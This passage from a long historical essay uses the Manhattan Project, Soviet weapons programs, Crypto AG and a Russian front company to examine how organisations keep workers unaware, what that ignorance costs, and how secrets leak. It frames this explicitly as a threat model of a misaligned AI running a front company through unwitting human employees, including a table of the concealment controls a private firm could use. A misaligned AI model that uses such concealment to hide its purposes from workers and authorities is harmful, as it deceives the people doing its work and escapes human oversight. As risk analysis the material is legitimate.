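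Both systems combined coercion with willing cooperation. The Americans backed their appeals to patriotism with the draft and the Espionage Act. Many Soviet scientists, including Sakharov at the time, believed that their country needed the bomb and might well have worked on it without being fenced in. The Americans had a much easier task, because their main secret had to last only about three years. It is hard to know whether workers at Oak Ridge would have stayed so quiet for twenty years.

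An ordinary employer could have used some of these controls. Others needed a government.

| Control | What a private employer can do | What the state added |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Check references and records | FBI and secret police files |
| Separation | Fences, badges, separate buildings | Soldiers, and the power to clear farmers off the land |
| Silence | Contracts and dismissal | Prosecution |
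| Informants | Ask employees to report on colleagues | Surveillance of hotels and towns |
| Censorship | Monitor its own computers and telephones | Opening private mail, restraining the press |
| Dependence | High pay and company housing | Control over who could live in a whole town |
| Stopping departures | Bonuses for staying | Wartime job rules, the draft, exit permits, exile |

Without a government's help, a company fronting for a misaligned AI could use only the measures in the middle column. It could pay well, divide up the work and fire people who gossiped, but it could not stop a technician from going home and telling his wife or the police about his strange employer.

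A misaligned AI working through a private company would also lack the Army's ability to ask officials to stop inquiring, and the company would have to let inspectors in. The National Labor Relations Board, the tax office and the fire inspector all had reasons to ask what was going on at Oak Ridge. During the war, the labor board agreed to put aside union petitions at project sites because public hearings might have revealed secrets.

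## What ignorance costs in safety and output

The fences and silence that kept the railroad man, the calutron operator and the chemist from working out the secret together also made it harder for them to work out anything else together, such as whether two jobs that were safe separately were dangerous side by side.

A worker who doesn't know what a substance is can still follow rules about it, but those rules cover only the problems their author foresaw. If something else goes wrong, the worker has nothing to reason from. He may not notice the danger, and if he has to improvise, he may make it worse. He also can't tell which oddities are worth reporting, so he will probably report only the faults his training covered.

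### Uranium on both sides of a wall

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos who later won a Nobel Prize, saw this happen at Oak Ridge. The plant could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 its samples contained, whatever instructions Los Alamos sent. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what the plant was doing. The Army objected because it wanted Los Alamos's information to stay there, but Segrè went. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. When they said yes, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

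The Army had considered this danger but misjudged it. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, which Feynman puts at about 20 kilograms, and that the plant would never hold that much. But a chain reaction can start with much less uranium in water. A uranium-235 atom can split when a neutron hits it, releasing more neutrons that can split other atoms. Slow neutrons are much better at this than fast ones, and water slows them down. Feynman says that water reduces the amount needed to less than a tenth, then corrects himself to a hundredth. Modern safety handbooks give about 23 kilograms for a metal sphere surrounded by water and about 0.8 kilograms for the most dangerous solution, so the true reduction is nearly 30-fold. A solution that reaches this critical mass releases a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby, though it does not explode like a bomb.

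Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the plant could safely keep together. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room but not the boxes in another room on the other side of the wall.

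Neutrons can pass through an ordinary wall. Suppose there is an identical stack of boxes on each side, and each fission in one stack leads on average to $k$ more fissions in that stack and $c$ in the other. A stack on its own is safe if $k$ is less than 1, because any chain reaction dies out. The two together are safe only if

$$k + c < 1$$

If, for illustration, $k$ were 0.95 and $c$ were 0.06, either room would be safe with the other empty, but the two together would not be, because the sum is 1.01. A storekeeper could stay within a sensible limit for his own room and still help to cause an accident. He had no reason to ask what was next door, since hardly any other stored material becomes dangerous because there is more of it behind the wall. Segrè also missed the boxes next door, although he understood neutrons very well.

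The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman answered that they could not follow rules they did not understand. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were given that explanation. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

Feynman recommended adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes further apart. Rules alone could have covered both remedies. The explanation mattered more when Oak Ridge's engineers set up small groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant that would handle the enriched material. When Feynman came back a few months later, their design was supposed to prevent uranium from building up if any single valve stuck. He couldn't read the blueprints, so he pointed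 to a symbol he hoped was a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and found a real fault, which they could recognize because they now knew what they were trying to prevent.

Feynman told this story for laughs about thirty years later. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* supports only his account of going to Oak Ridge briefly to help with safety measures. His claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up cannot be checked. The people he informed were also managers, engineers and technical staff, so the Army had let more people know but still kept the operators unaware.

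### The computing group at Los Alamos

Los Alamos also had unaware workers. Soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, whom the Army had picked for their technical ability, ran a room of IBM punched-card machines, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant. They were simulating implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it reaches critical mass. Each deck of cards went through the adding, multiplying and sorting machines in a fixed order, and one trip around the room advanced the simulated explosion by one small step in time.

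When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got permission from the security staff for him to give the soldiers a lecture on what they were doing. By Feynman's account, they had solved three problems in the nine months before and solved nine in the three months after. That is a rise from one problem every three months to three a month:

$$\frac{9/3}{3/9} = 9$$

Two historians at Los Alamos give figures that imply a smaller improvement. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, counts eight implosion problems finished between April 1944, when the machines started work, and the end of that year, or about 0.9 a month. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, finds that the group finished 12 between April and July 1945, or three a month. By these figures, the group became about 3.4 times as fast. Feynman's own numbers also vary, since later in the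 same talk a colleague credits the group with nearly two problems a month.

Even the smaller improvement does not measure the effect of the lecture, because other things had changed. From November 1944 the group had special multiplying machines, two of which could also divide. Before that, dividing by a number meant finding its reciprocal in another deck of cards and then multiplying. In January 1945 Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who had helped design the system but, according to Feynman, had become too absorbed in playing with the machines to supervise anybody. The soldiers also had more practice by then, and the first bomb test that July gave them a deadline.

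The timing somewhat favors Feynman's explanation, though the date of his lecture is uncertain. Archer says Feynman probably gave it in March 1945. The group finished nothing that month, although the new machines had been there since November and the new boss since January. Its output jumped in April.

The largest improvement came from running up to three problems at once. The soldiers gave each problem its own color of card and used machines that would otherwise have stood idle. Lewis says the soldiers devised this method after they learned what the work was for, so it may be how the knowledge raised their output and should not be counted as a separate cause.

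The soldiers also found a quick way to correct mistakes. A wrong number on one card affected only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, then a few more in the cycle after that. Instead of starting again, the soldiers reran about ten cards from around the mistake. This small deck went through the machines faster than the full deck of fifty, so it could catch up and replace the bad cards. To think of this, they had to understand how each step of the calculation affected the next, but they did not have to know that the calculation was about a bomb. Learning about the bomb gave them a reason to care, and they began working at night without supervision. We can't tell from Feynman's account how much they gained from understanding the numbers and how much from knowing they were helping to win the war.

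Lewis says nobody gave the same explanation to the laboratory's hand-computing group, which grew to about 25 people, mostly women, using desk calculators. The group was still very productive. Before the IBM machines arrived, the physicists tested the procedure on the women, each of whom did one operation and passed the result on, and they worked as fast as the physicists expected the machines to. In a later race, they kept up with the real machines for about two days before they tired. Their supervisor, Mary Frankel, wrote out every step on a form, and the group did its more important calculations twice to catch errors. As with the calutron operators, ignorance seems to have done little harm to their work because somebody else had worked out the procedure and the results were checked. But several of the women were married to scientists on the project and may have guessed more than they were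 told.

### When the danger has no name

At Silver Pharm, a St. Petersburg company that said it was developing antidotes, the junior staff brought their own lab coats. Nadezhda Zavyalova told The Insider that their only other protection was gloves and fume hoods, and the hoods worked poorly. She could smell chlorine in the room after experiments with it, so she knew to worry. But most of the time she did not know what the rats had been exposed to, and some of the more dangerous substances in the laboratory had no smell.

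Nerve agents narrow the pupils and cause sweating and heavy salivation. A worker who doesn't know she is near one may mistake these signs for an ordinary illness and not get help. Zavyalova does not say that she was poisoned, and a company that paid its staff so little might have had bad ventilation even without a secret. But she could not judge how dangerous the bad ventilation was. She resigned to protect her health, so the company also lost a trained worker.

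In 1994 a group of workers at Area 51, the secret American air base at Groom Lake in Nevada, sued the government anonymously, along with Helen Frost, the widow of a sheet-metal worker. They said the base had burned hazardous waste in open trenches and that the smoke had caused skin and breathing problems. They had not been able to find out which chemicals they had breathed, and wanted to know partly so that their doctors could treat them.

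The Air Force invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if releasing it would harm national security. The judge ruled that environmental law required the government to publish its inventory of the base's hazardous waste unless the president granted an exemption, and President Clinton granted one in September 1995. An appeals court ruled against the workers in January 1998, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case later that year. No court decided whether the smoke had harmed anyone. These workers may have known that the base tested secret aircraft, but their ignorance of the chemicals hurt them, even after they left, because a doctor cannot easily test for a substance that the government refuses to identify.

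The evidence of harm is much stronger at Chelyabinsk-40, the Soviet plutonium town. According to figures Soviet specialists published around 1990, reactor workers received an average dose of about 94 rem in 1949, and workers at the plutonium separation plant averaged about 113 rem in 1951. The American limit for radiation workers today is 5 rem a year. Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than 1,500 of the plant's workers.

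It is less clear how much of this was due to ignorance. When the first reactor's aluminum tubes corroded in early 1949, the staff had no spare uranium, so they had to pull out the radioactive fuel and sort out the reusable pieces. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, knew as much about radiation as almost anyone in the country, yet he examined the pieces himself in the reactor hall and received a large dose. Hurry and shortages would have caused heavy exposures even if everyone had understood the risk. Secrecy probably made things worse for the repairmen, cleaners and soldiers, who could not see or smell the danger and so had less reason to put up with tiresome precautions.

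### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, killing at least 68 people. The National Security Archive attributes the release to maintenance staff failing to replace a vent filter. Ken Alibek adds in *Biohazard* that one shift removed a clogged filter and left a note but did not record the removal in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery with no filter in place. The men responsible for the filter apparently knew they were making anthrax. The accident came from one shift failing to inform the next, which can happen in any factory.

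The secrecy harmed people outside the plant after the release. Most of the victims had been downwind, some of them near a ceramics factory, and didn't know there were spores in the air. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, which was plausible because anthrax was common among animals in the area, but this meant that anyone who had been careful about meat could think they were safe. Because inhaled spores can take weeks to make a person ill, antibiotics might have saved many of the victims if somebody had told them to seek treatment because of where they had been that day.

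The authorities gave antibiotics and vaccinations in the affected part of the city, so the false story did not prevent all useful treatment. Nobody can say how many of the dead would have lived if people had known the truth. Even Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the cause.

The meat story also misled scientists abroad. American intelligence analysts rejected it, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had examined the evidence for the CIA, called it "completely plausible" in 1988. Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Meselson then led a team to the city, where the victims' autopsy slides showed signs of inhaled anthrax. After a second visit, the team placed nearly all the victims within a narrow plume from Compound 19. Meselson published the finding in 1994, fifteen years after the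 outbreak, when it could no longer help doctors treat the victims.

### Groves and Szilard

In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves argues that compartmentalization made the Manhattan Project more efficient because it made people "stick to their knitting." A physicist who knew about every problem might spend his time on the most interesting one instead of his own. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, says Groves understood that the scientists' work was only one of many critical parts of the project. Groves also had to think about contractors, materials and thousands of builders, and a clever new idea could delay them all.

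He had a safeguard against some of the harm. Anyone who thought something would delay the project by even a day was supposed to telephone him directly, regardless of rank. This was a good rule, but people could use it only if they knew enough to recognize a delay, so nobody in the storerooms at Oak Ridge would have called about the boxes next door.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the chain reaction from the beginning, thought Groves was completely wrong about compartmentalization. In testimony quoted by the National Counterintelligence Center, he told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier. "We did not put two and two together," he said, because related facts were kept in different compartments.

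Szilard (1944) wrote *Proposed Conversation with Bush* for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. He says that from the fall of 1940, rules prevented him and Enrico Fermi, who were measuring fission at Columbia University, from talking freely with Harold Urey's group, which was working on isotope separation at the same university. As a result, they did not realize that separated uranium-235 could make a lightweight bomb. British physicists who could discuss both subjects did realize it, and their government told the Americans in the middle of 1941.

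This is good evidence that compartmentalization hid an important idea, but not for a figure of eighteen months. Less than a year passed between the fall of 1940 and the British message, and the same memo also attributes delays before the end of 1941 to poor funding. The rules also came two years before Groves took over, so they are weak evidence of how he ran the project.

Szilard has a better complaint about what he calls the "question-answer game" of the period after Groves arrived. DuPont would ask the scientists in Chicago what distance between the Hanford reactors would be safe. Since that was all it asked, they made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answered ten miles. Szilard says they would have given a very different answer if DuPont had asked them to balance safety against roads, railroads and lost time. An expert who sees only one part of a decision has little reason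 to risk being wrong about that part, since other people bear the consequences of his caution.

Szilard sometimes misjudged the results, however. He gave the Hanford reactors hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time and doubted that K-25 had better odds, but both worked. DuPont's engineers had also added about 500 fuel channels to the scientists' design as a precaution. When a fission product that nobody had allowed for began absorbing neutrons in the first reactor in September 1944, the extra fuel kept the reactor going.

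Other scientists wanted a less drastic change than Szilard did. In December 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, suggested increasing the number of responsible people who were free of compartmentalization, which would have enlarged the informed group without telling everybody. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because he found compartmentalization depressing, so the project lost an able man it had already trusted with its secrets.

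### Routine work and changing conditions

Groves was probably right about work that somebody had already made routine, such as tending a calutron or filling in Mary Frankel's forms, but Szilard was right about research, because nobody can predict which facts a scientist will need to combine.

A job can also change from one kind to the other without looking any different. The men who wheeled the green solution through Oak Ridge had practiced with ordinary uranium because it was safe in the container they used. Enriched uranium would have looked the same and gone through the same steps, so they would have seen no reason to slow down. A project that relies on unaware workers therefore needs informed people who notice when the old rules are no longer safe. Segrè noticed only because he had insisted on going there after instructions from a distance had failed.

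Workers who are wrong only about whom they work for cause a different kind of loss. Crypto AG's engineers could recognize faults and improvise very well, but they did so for the employer they thought they had. Mengia Caflisch's ignorance made her work harmful to the people secretly paying for it, without making her strong cipher any weaker.

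## How workers found out, and what they did then

Mengia Caflisch became suspicious of Crypto AG because she knew what a good cipher machine should do, and the company's machines fell short. Most people at Oak Ridge and Hanford had no such standard. They noticed many odd things, but to understand them they needed enough science to work out the explanation, an informed person willing to tell them, or news from outside.

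Compartmentalization makes guessing and disclosure less likely, but it does little about a burglar, a reporter or a foreign government.

### Guesses

People at Oak Ridge joked that they were making the front halves of horses and shipping them to Washington for assembly. At Hanford, where everyone knew DuPont was in charge, one rumor was that the plant made nylon stockings. Others guessed poison gas or a new fuel. Nobody counted the guesses at the time, so the share of workers who guessed correctly is unknown. Memories collected after August 1945 are a poor guide because people can easily come to believe they had known all along.

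The boxcars that left Oak Ridge empty wrongly suggested that the plant produced nothing. President Truman mentioned this puzzle in his statement on August 6, 1945, and explained that the explosive charge was very small. Even a perfect plant would have needed about 140 kilograms of natural uranium to get one kilogram of uranium-235. Many of the boxcars were probably bringing building materials, coal and food, which would have stayed at the site whatever the plant made.

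The size of the place was just as hard to interpret. In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued that nobody could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. According to the physicist Edward Teller, when Bohr later saw what the Americans were building, he said they had done just that. A bricklayer looking at the same buildings could conclude only that the government badly wanted whatever they were for.

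Much of the physics was in public libraries. In September 1940 the Saturday Evening Post published a long article on uranium-235 by the science reporter William Laurence, and the government later asked librarians to withdraw the issue. In 1943, when William Wilcox risked prison if he repeated the word uranium, several Protestant ministers in the South gave sermons contrasting the power of God with "the devastating energy contained in minute quantities of Uranium 235," according to the Federation of American Scientists. Agents traced the phrase to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. In March 1944, the magazine Astounding Science Fiction printed a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium-235 bomb. Agents questioned Cartmill and his editor, who said the science came from published work.

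The ministers and the science fiction readers knew what uranium-235 might do, but not that anyone was producing it in Tennessee. The calutron operators could see that their plant was producing something, but most had never heard of uranium-235. Someone who knew about both the material and the plant could make a very good guess at the plant's purpose. Katharine Way, a nuclear physicist at the University of Tennessee, needed only a rumor of a big project in Chicago to make her guess. According to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein 2015), she telephoned her former teacher John Wheeler and talked her way into a job on the project.

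Even missing information could be a clue to a specialist. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

Workers also had reasons not to guess at the plant's purpose. According to the National Park Service, several calutron operators told interviewers that coworkers had suddenly disappeared from their jobs, often because they had asked too many questions. Some of these stories may be true, but so many people left Y-12 every month for ordinary reasons that an operator would often have seen a coworker disappear, and she could easily have assumed that asking questions was the cause. True or not, the stories helped security officers, because a woman who believed them would keep her questions to herself.

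Others were not curious. At Silver Pharm, Nadezhda Zavyalova translated articles for the officers about acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that nerve agents attack. She told The Insider that most of the time she neither knew nor cared what the animals were being given. She had the training to become suspicious, but she was doing a poorly paid job that seemed to have a respectable purpose.

### Loose talk and a newspaper story

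The Manhattan District History, the Army's history of the Manhattan Project, records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 on. Officials also took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. Besides these, the Federation of American Scientists lists about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage.

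These figures count only the cases that agents opened, so they are a poor measure of how much got out. Some cases, like the sermons, involved no one on the project, and agents would never have heard about most of what people told their husbands and wives. The figures do suggest that talk was common and that most of it did little damage, because the talkers knew so little. For example, the Oak Ridge secretary who lost her job over a letter about "the product" could not have said what it was.

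An unaware worker could also learn the truth from someone outside the facility, even someone working for a foreign government. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, later testified that he first learned he was working on an atomic bomb from his wife, when she visited him in November 1944. She had heard it from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who was recruiting for Soviet intelligence. Soviet intelligence had learned the purpose of the work while Army security was still keeping it from Greenglass.

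Newspapers sometimes exposed part of the secret. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press published an article by John Raper, who had come across Los Alamos on a vacation in New Mexico. He described a forbidden, government-run city and named Oppenheimer as its head. He was much less accurate about the work, repeating rumors of chemical warfare and a ray that would stop the engines of German aircraft. Groves was furious and looked into having Raper drafted, but Raper was in his seventies. Few other papers took up the story, and the project carried on.

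An exposure can therefore name the site and the man in charge and still leave the secret largely intact. Even a completely accurate exposure can fail because nobody acts on it, as Peter Frutiger found when he told the Swiss police who owned Crypto AG. Hagen (2022) similarly argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that people with a secret often need only keep most of the relevant public from believing it, and that a plausible denial may be enough.

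### The spies

The most damaging leaks went undetected. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a page from the Manhattan District History in which officials wrongly claim that their agents had prevented anyone from passing on a substantial amount of information. Wellerstein writes that Groves's security staff did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos, despite the censorship and telephone monitoring there.

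The most valuable of these spies were people the project had deliberately informed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, worked on the theory of implosion. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, was nineteen when he decided to give its secrets to the Soviet Union. Both men passed on information they had been given to do their jobs. Greenglass knew less, but after his wife's visit he knew what his sketches of parts were for. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer.

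Fuchs also worked hard and was well liked. In his confession in January 1950, he said that he had set up "two separate compartments" in his mind, one for his friendships and another to stop him from giving himself away. His colleagues were astonished when they heard. An employer looking for signs of disloyalty in Fuchs's work would have found none. Hall remained free for the rest of his life, although the FBI had a good idea by the 1950s of what he had done.

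The spies still had to get the information out. A meeting between weapons scientists and Soviet diplomats would have attracted attention because security staff watched both groups. Wellerstein explains that this made a courier important. Harry Gold, an unremarkable chemist whom nobody was watching, collected papers from Fuchs and Greenglass and carried them to Soviet officers. When the FBI caught him, he told them everything, and the network collapsed.

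George Koval, the best-known spy at Oak Ridge, at first seems to be an exception. He was born in Iowa in 1913, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932, and studied chemistry in Moscow. Soviet military intelligence sent him back to the United States in 1940. The US Army, unaware of this, drafted him, sent him to college to study electrical engineering, and posted him to Oak Ridge in 1944.

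Koval's job there was to check radiation levels. He had to visit many buildings and know what was radioactive, so the Army gave him access to much of the site. Arnold Kramish, a physicist who knew him, remembered that Koval even had his own jeep. In 1945 the Army moved him to Dayton, Ohio, where a secret laboratory prepared polonium for the device that started the chain reaction in the plutonium bomb. He left for the Soviet Union in 1948, and the FBI worked out only in the 1950s that he had been a Soviet spy.

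Koval was thus an informed employee too. Like Feynman's explanations to the plant's engineers, his job existed for safety reasons, and it gave a spy a legitimate reason to enter most of the compartments. In 2007 President Putin posthumously made him a Hero of the Russian Federation, the country's highest honor, and Russian officials said he had considerably shortened the time the Soviet Union needed to build a bomb. That may be true, but the government that honored him is not a neutral judge, and it remains uncertain how much his reports added to those of Fuchs and Hall.

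None of the known atomic spies was a calutron operator. There were thousands of operators to recruit, but they could have told Soviet intelligence little more than how to adjust their controls.

### Estimating the chance of a leak

If only informed people can reveal the whole secret, the risk of exposure should depend on how many of them there are. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a formula for this relationship. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon be exposed.

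Suppose that $N$ people know a secret and each has a probability $p$ of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. One person keeps quiet for the year with probability $1-p$. If they all behave independently, everyone keeps quiet with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that somebody talks is $1-(1-p)^N$. Grimes uses this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks arrive at random, like cars at a traffic light. The probability $L$ of at least one leak within $t$ years is then

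$$L = 1 - e^{-t\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]}$$

He estimated $p$ from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave about 245 in a million.

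For a secret that has to last three years, which is close to what Groves needed, the formula gives the following results.

| People who know | $p$ = 4 in a million | $p$ = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 48% |
| 125,000 | 69% | 95% |

With the lower value of $p$, telling everyone at the project's peak would have raised the risk of a leak from about 1 percent to 69 percent. If that value is right, this is a good argument for keeping workers unaware. With the higher value, a secret shared by only a thousand people has an almost 50 percent chance of leaking.

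The formula also limits the result for large groups. Grimes uses the probability in square brackets as an average number of leaks. A probability can't exceed 1, although an average number of leaks can, so the result for three years never rises above 95 percent, however many people know. Replacing that probability with $Np$ would raise the 69 percent figure to 78 percent but hardly change the result for 1,000 people.

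Readers found a more serious mistake within days of publication. Grimes had used the same formula for groups that shrink as members die, and some of his curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time. But a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk as the number of people changes:

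$$L = 1 - e^{-\int_0^t \left[1-(1-p)^{N(s)}\right]ds}$$

When $N$ is constant, the integral equals $t$ times the bracket, so the original formula still holds. Grimes's main results assumed a group of constant size, so the correction did not change them.

Grimes's choice of cases is a bigger problem than the algebra. All three secrets he used came out, and no one can add those that never did, because outsiders don't know about them. Hagen takes this point from the philosopher David Coady. A leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the total years that people spent knowing the secret, so leaving out the secrets that survived makes the denominator too small and $p$ too high. Grimes concedes that this may have happened but thinks his other assumptions more than compensate. For example, he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency as informed, though far fewer would have known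 about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, his estimate for that case would be 30 times higher. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

The same generous counting is a problem when Grimes turns to supposed conspiracies. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that Grimes treats every employee of the organizations concerned as a conspirator and does not consider that a small group inside them might have kept the rest ignorant. Grimes does say that only people with adequate knowledge should count, but argues that other scientists would notice false data. That is reasonable for climate science, which anyone can check, but at Oak Ridge, counting every employee would have made $N$ more than thirty times too large.

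People also don't keep secrets independently of one another. A clerk may become more careful after seeing a colleague go to prison for talking, or may talk too if the newspapers praise the colleague. The formula also gives no weight to unaware workers, although they can reveal fragments that an informed outsider could put together. Compartmentalization limits the harm from each fragment but doesn't eliminate it.

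The Manhattan Project's leak rate depends heavily on what counts as a leak. Even if the workforce had stayed at its peak from September 1943 until the end of 1946, 1,500 cases of loose talk would be about one for every 280 worker-years, nearly 900 times Grimes's lowest rate. If 3,000 people knew the secret for three years and five of them spied, the rate of espionage would be over 100 times Grimes's lowest rate. No one exposed the bomb to the public, which is the only kind of leak his formula covers, but Moscow learned much of the secret before most workers at Oak Ridge did.

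### Oak Ridge after the announcement

On August 6, 1945, the government itself told the workers what their plants were for. Truman's statement named Oak Ridge and the Hanford area, and people who had avoided the subject for two years heard the news on the radio or from a supervisor.

Ruth Huddleston was at work when the announcement came. She first thought that the war was over and her boyfriend would be coming home. Then she heard how many people the bomb had killed. In an interview quoted by the National Park Service, she says, "I didn't much like that idea that I had a part in it." She still disliked it decades later, though she also thought somebody had to do such things in a war.

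Her mixture of relief and unease is more believable than a simple story of pride or horror, but it is hard to know how typical it was. Museums could interview only people who had lived long enough and were willing to talk, and those people had had many years to decide what they thought. Gladys Evans did not know what an atomic bomb was, so she could not have reacted to the news in August as she might have a year later.

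The workers staged no large walkout in protest, but they had little time for one. Japan announced its surrender eight days after the news. In September Tennessee Eastman began shutting down the Alpha calutrons because K-25 could now do the same work more cheaply, and many of the operators lost their jobs. So most of these women never had to decide, over months or years, whether to keep making uranium for bombs.

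Hanford is a better test because it kept making plutonium until the 1980s. Its employees now knew what the plutonium was for, and the plant still found enough people to make it. The United States was at peace for much of that time, although the Cold War gave the workers an enemy, and the jobs were good. The workforce also changed, since anyone who objected in 1945 could leave and those who came later had accepted the purpose before they applied.

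### Scientists who already knew

The informed scientists had more time to object, and a few did. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and left by Christmas. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

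Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but he showed that much of their file on him was false. They let him leave on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, so he told them he was going because he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He published his account only in 1985, and historians have questioned some of its details, including a remark about the Soviet Union that he attributed to Groves. He certainly left, though, and did not reveal the secret when he did.

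Most of the scientists who had doubts stayed and put them in writing. In July 1945, Leo Szilard circulated a petition in Chicago asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it. Wellerstein notes that the signers included Katharine Way and Jasper Jeffries, one of the few Black physicists on the project.

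Scientists at Oak Ridge, mainly at its plutonium research laboratory, sent two petitions of their own, one with 18 signatures and the other with 67. The larger group asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction, so that Japan could reconsider. Some of their colleagues argued in a counterpetition that American soldiers were entitled to any weapon that might save their lives.

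The 85 signers are better compared with the few people at Oak Ridge who knew about the bomb than with the town's population of 75,000. Almost no one else there could have signed, because they did not know there was a bomb to object to, so secrecy had removed most of the possible objectors as well as most of the possible spies.

The objections were also limited. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, only three chose keeping the bomb secret and not using it in the war. The largest group, 69 people, wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Nobody who signed a petition is known to have sabotaged equipment or gone to a newspaper in protest. The signers sent their appeals up through the Army, which was slow to pass them on. The papers reached the Secretary of War's office at the beginning of August, after the order to use the bomb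 had gone out. Truman was still away at the Potsdam conference and probably never saw them.

The scientists became much more outspoken once the secret was public. Way helped edit *One World or None*, a 1946 book about the dangers of atomic weapons, and groups from Oak Ridge and the other sites campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy.

### Learning the truth in peacetime

In 1974 the Soviet defense ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik a laboratory of his own, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists he could find, supposedly so that Soviet microbiology could compete with the West. He realized the laboratory's true purpose only after he had built it and it was running, according to his Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001). By then his career and a large staff depended on the program.

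Pasechnik said he repeatedly tried to move some of the research back to civilian uses. But after 1985 his institute also worked on turning a deadlier strain of plague into a weapon, so he must have kept working there for several years after he knew. He defected to Britain in 1989 while attending a scientific conference abroad. Wright's account rests largely on what Pasechnik told interviewers, and a defector has good reason to play down how early he knew and play up how hard he resisted. But his defection is beyond doubt, and it did more damage to the program than anything outsiders had discovered in the previous fifteen years.

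It also helped bring about the next defection. American and British pressure forced the Soviet government to open some sites, and in 1991 a Soviet delegation that included Ken Alibek (born Kanatjan Alibekov) visited former weapons facilities in the United States. Alibek had always known that Biopreparat made weapons, but in America he learned that the justification for them was false. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said he had firmly believed in a secret American program until he saw the abandoned buildings. A general had threatened to fire subordinates who came back without evidence of one. Alibek reported that there was no program, resigned his commission soon afterwards, and moved to the United States in 1992. Grimes's assumption that leaks are independent rules out this kind of connection between one leak and the next.

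Zavyalova had already left Silver Pharm when she found out. She quit in 2014, partly because the job paid only 22,000 rubles a month. Her supervisor tried to persuade her to stay, then let her work out two weeks' notice. After she and her husband left Russia, she needed details of her old jobs, so he searched for the company online. He found that it had closed in 2025 and that two of her former superiors were involved in a court case. They then read about the shared address and the possible link to Novichok.

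She learned the truth from public records and news reports, at least ten years after leaving. She told The Insider that she was shocked, and let it publish her name and employment record. This was easier from abroad, and it could no longer harm the company, which had ceased to exist. If she had found out in 2013, she would have had to decide what to do while living in St. Petersburg and working for officers.

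Oak Ridge is by far the largest of these cases, and its workers mostly accepted what they learned. But their own government had hidden the purpose from them during a war they wanted it to win, and the news came with the promise of peace. Huddleston could weigh her boyfriend's return against the deaths in Hiroshima. A worker who discovered that his employer was an enemy would have no such consolation, and because the work would not yet be finished, he could still stop doing it.

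## AI agents as employers: what has been observed

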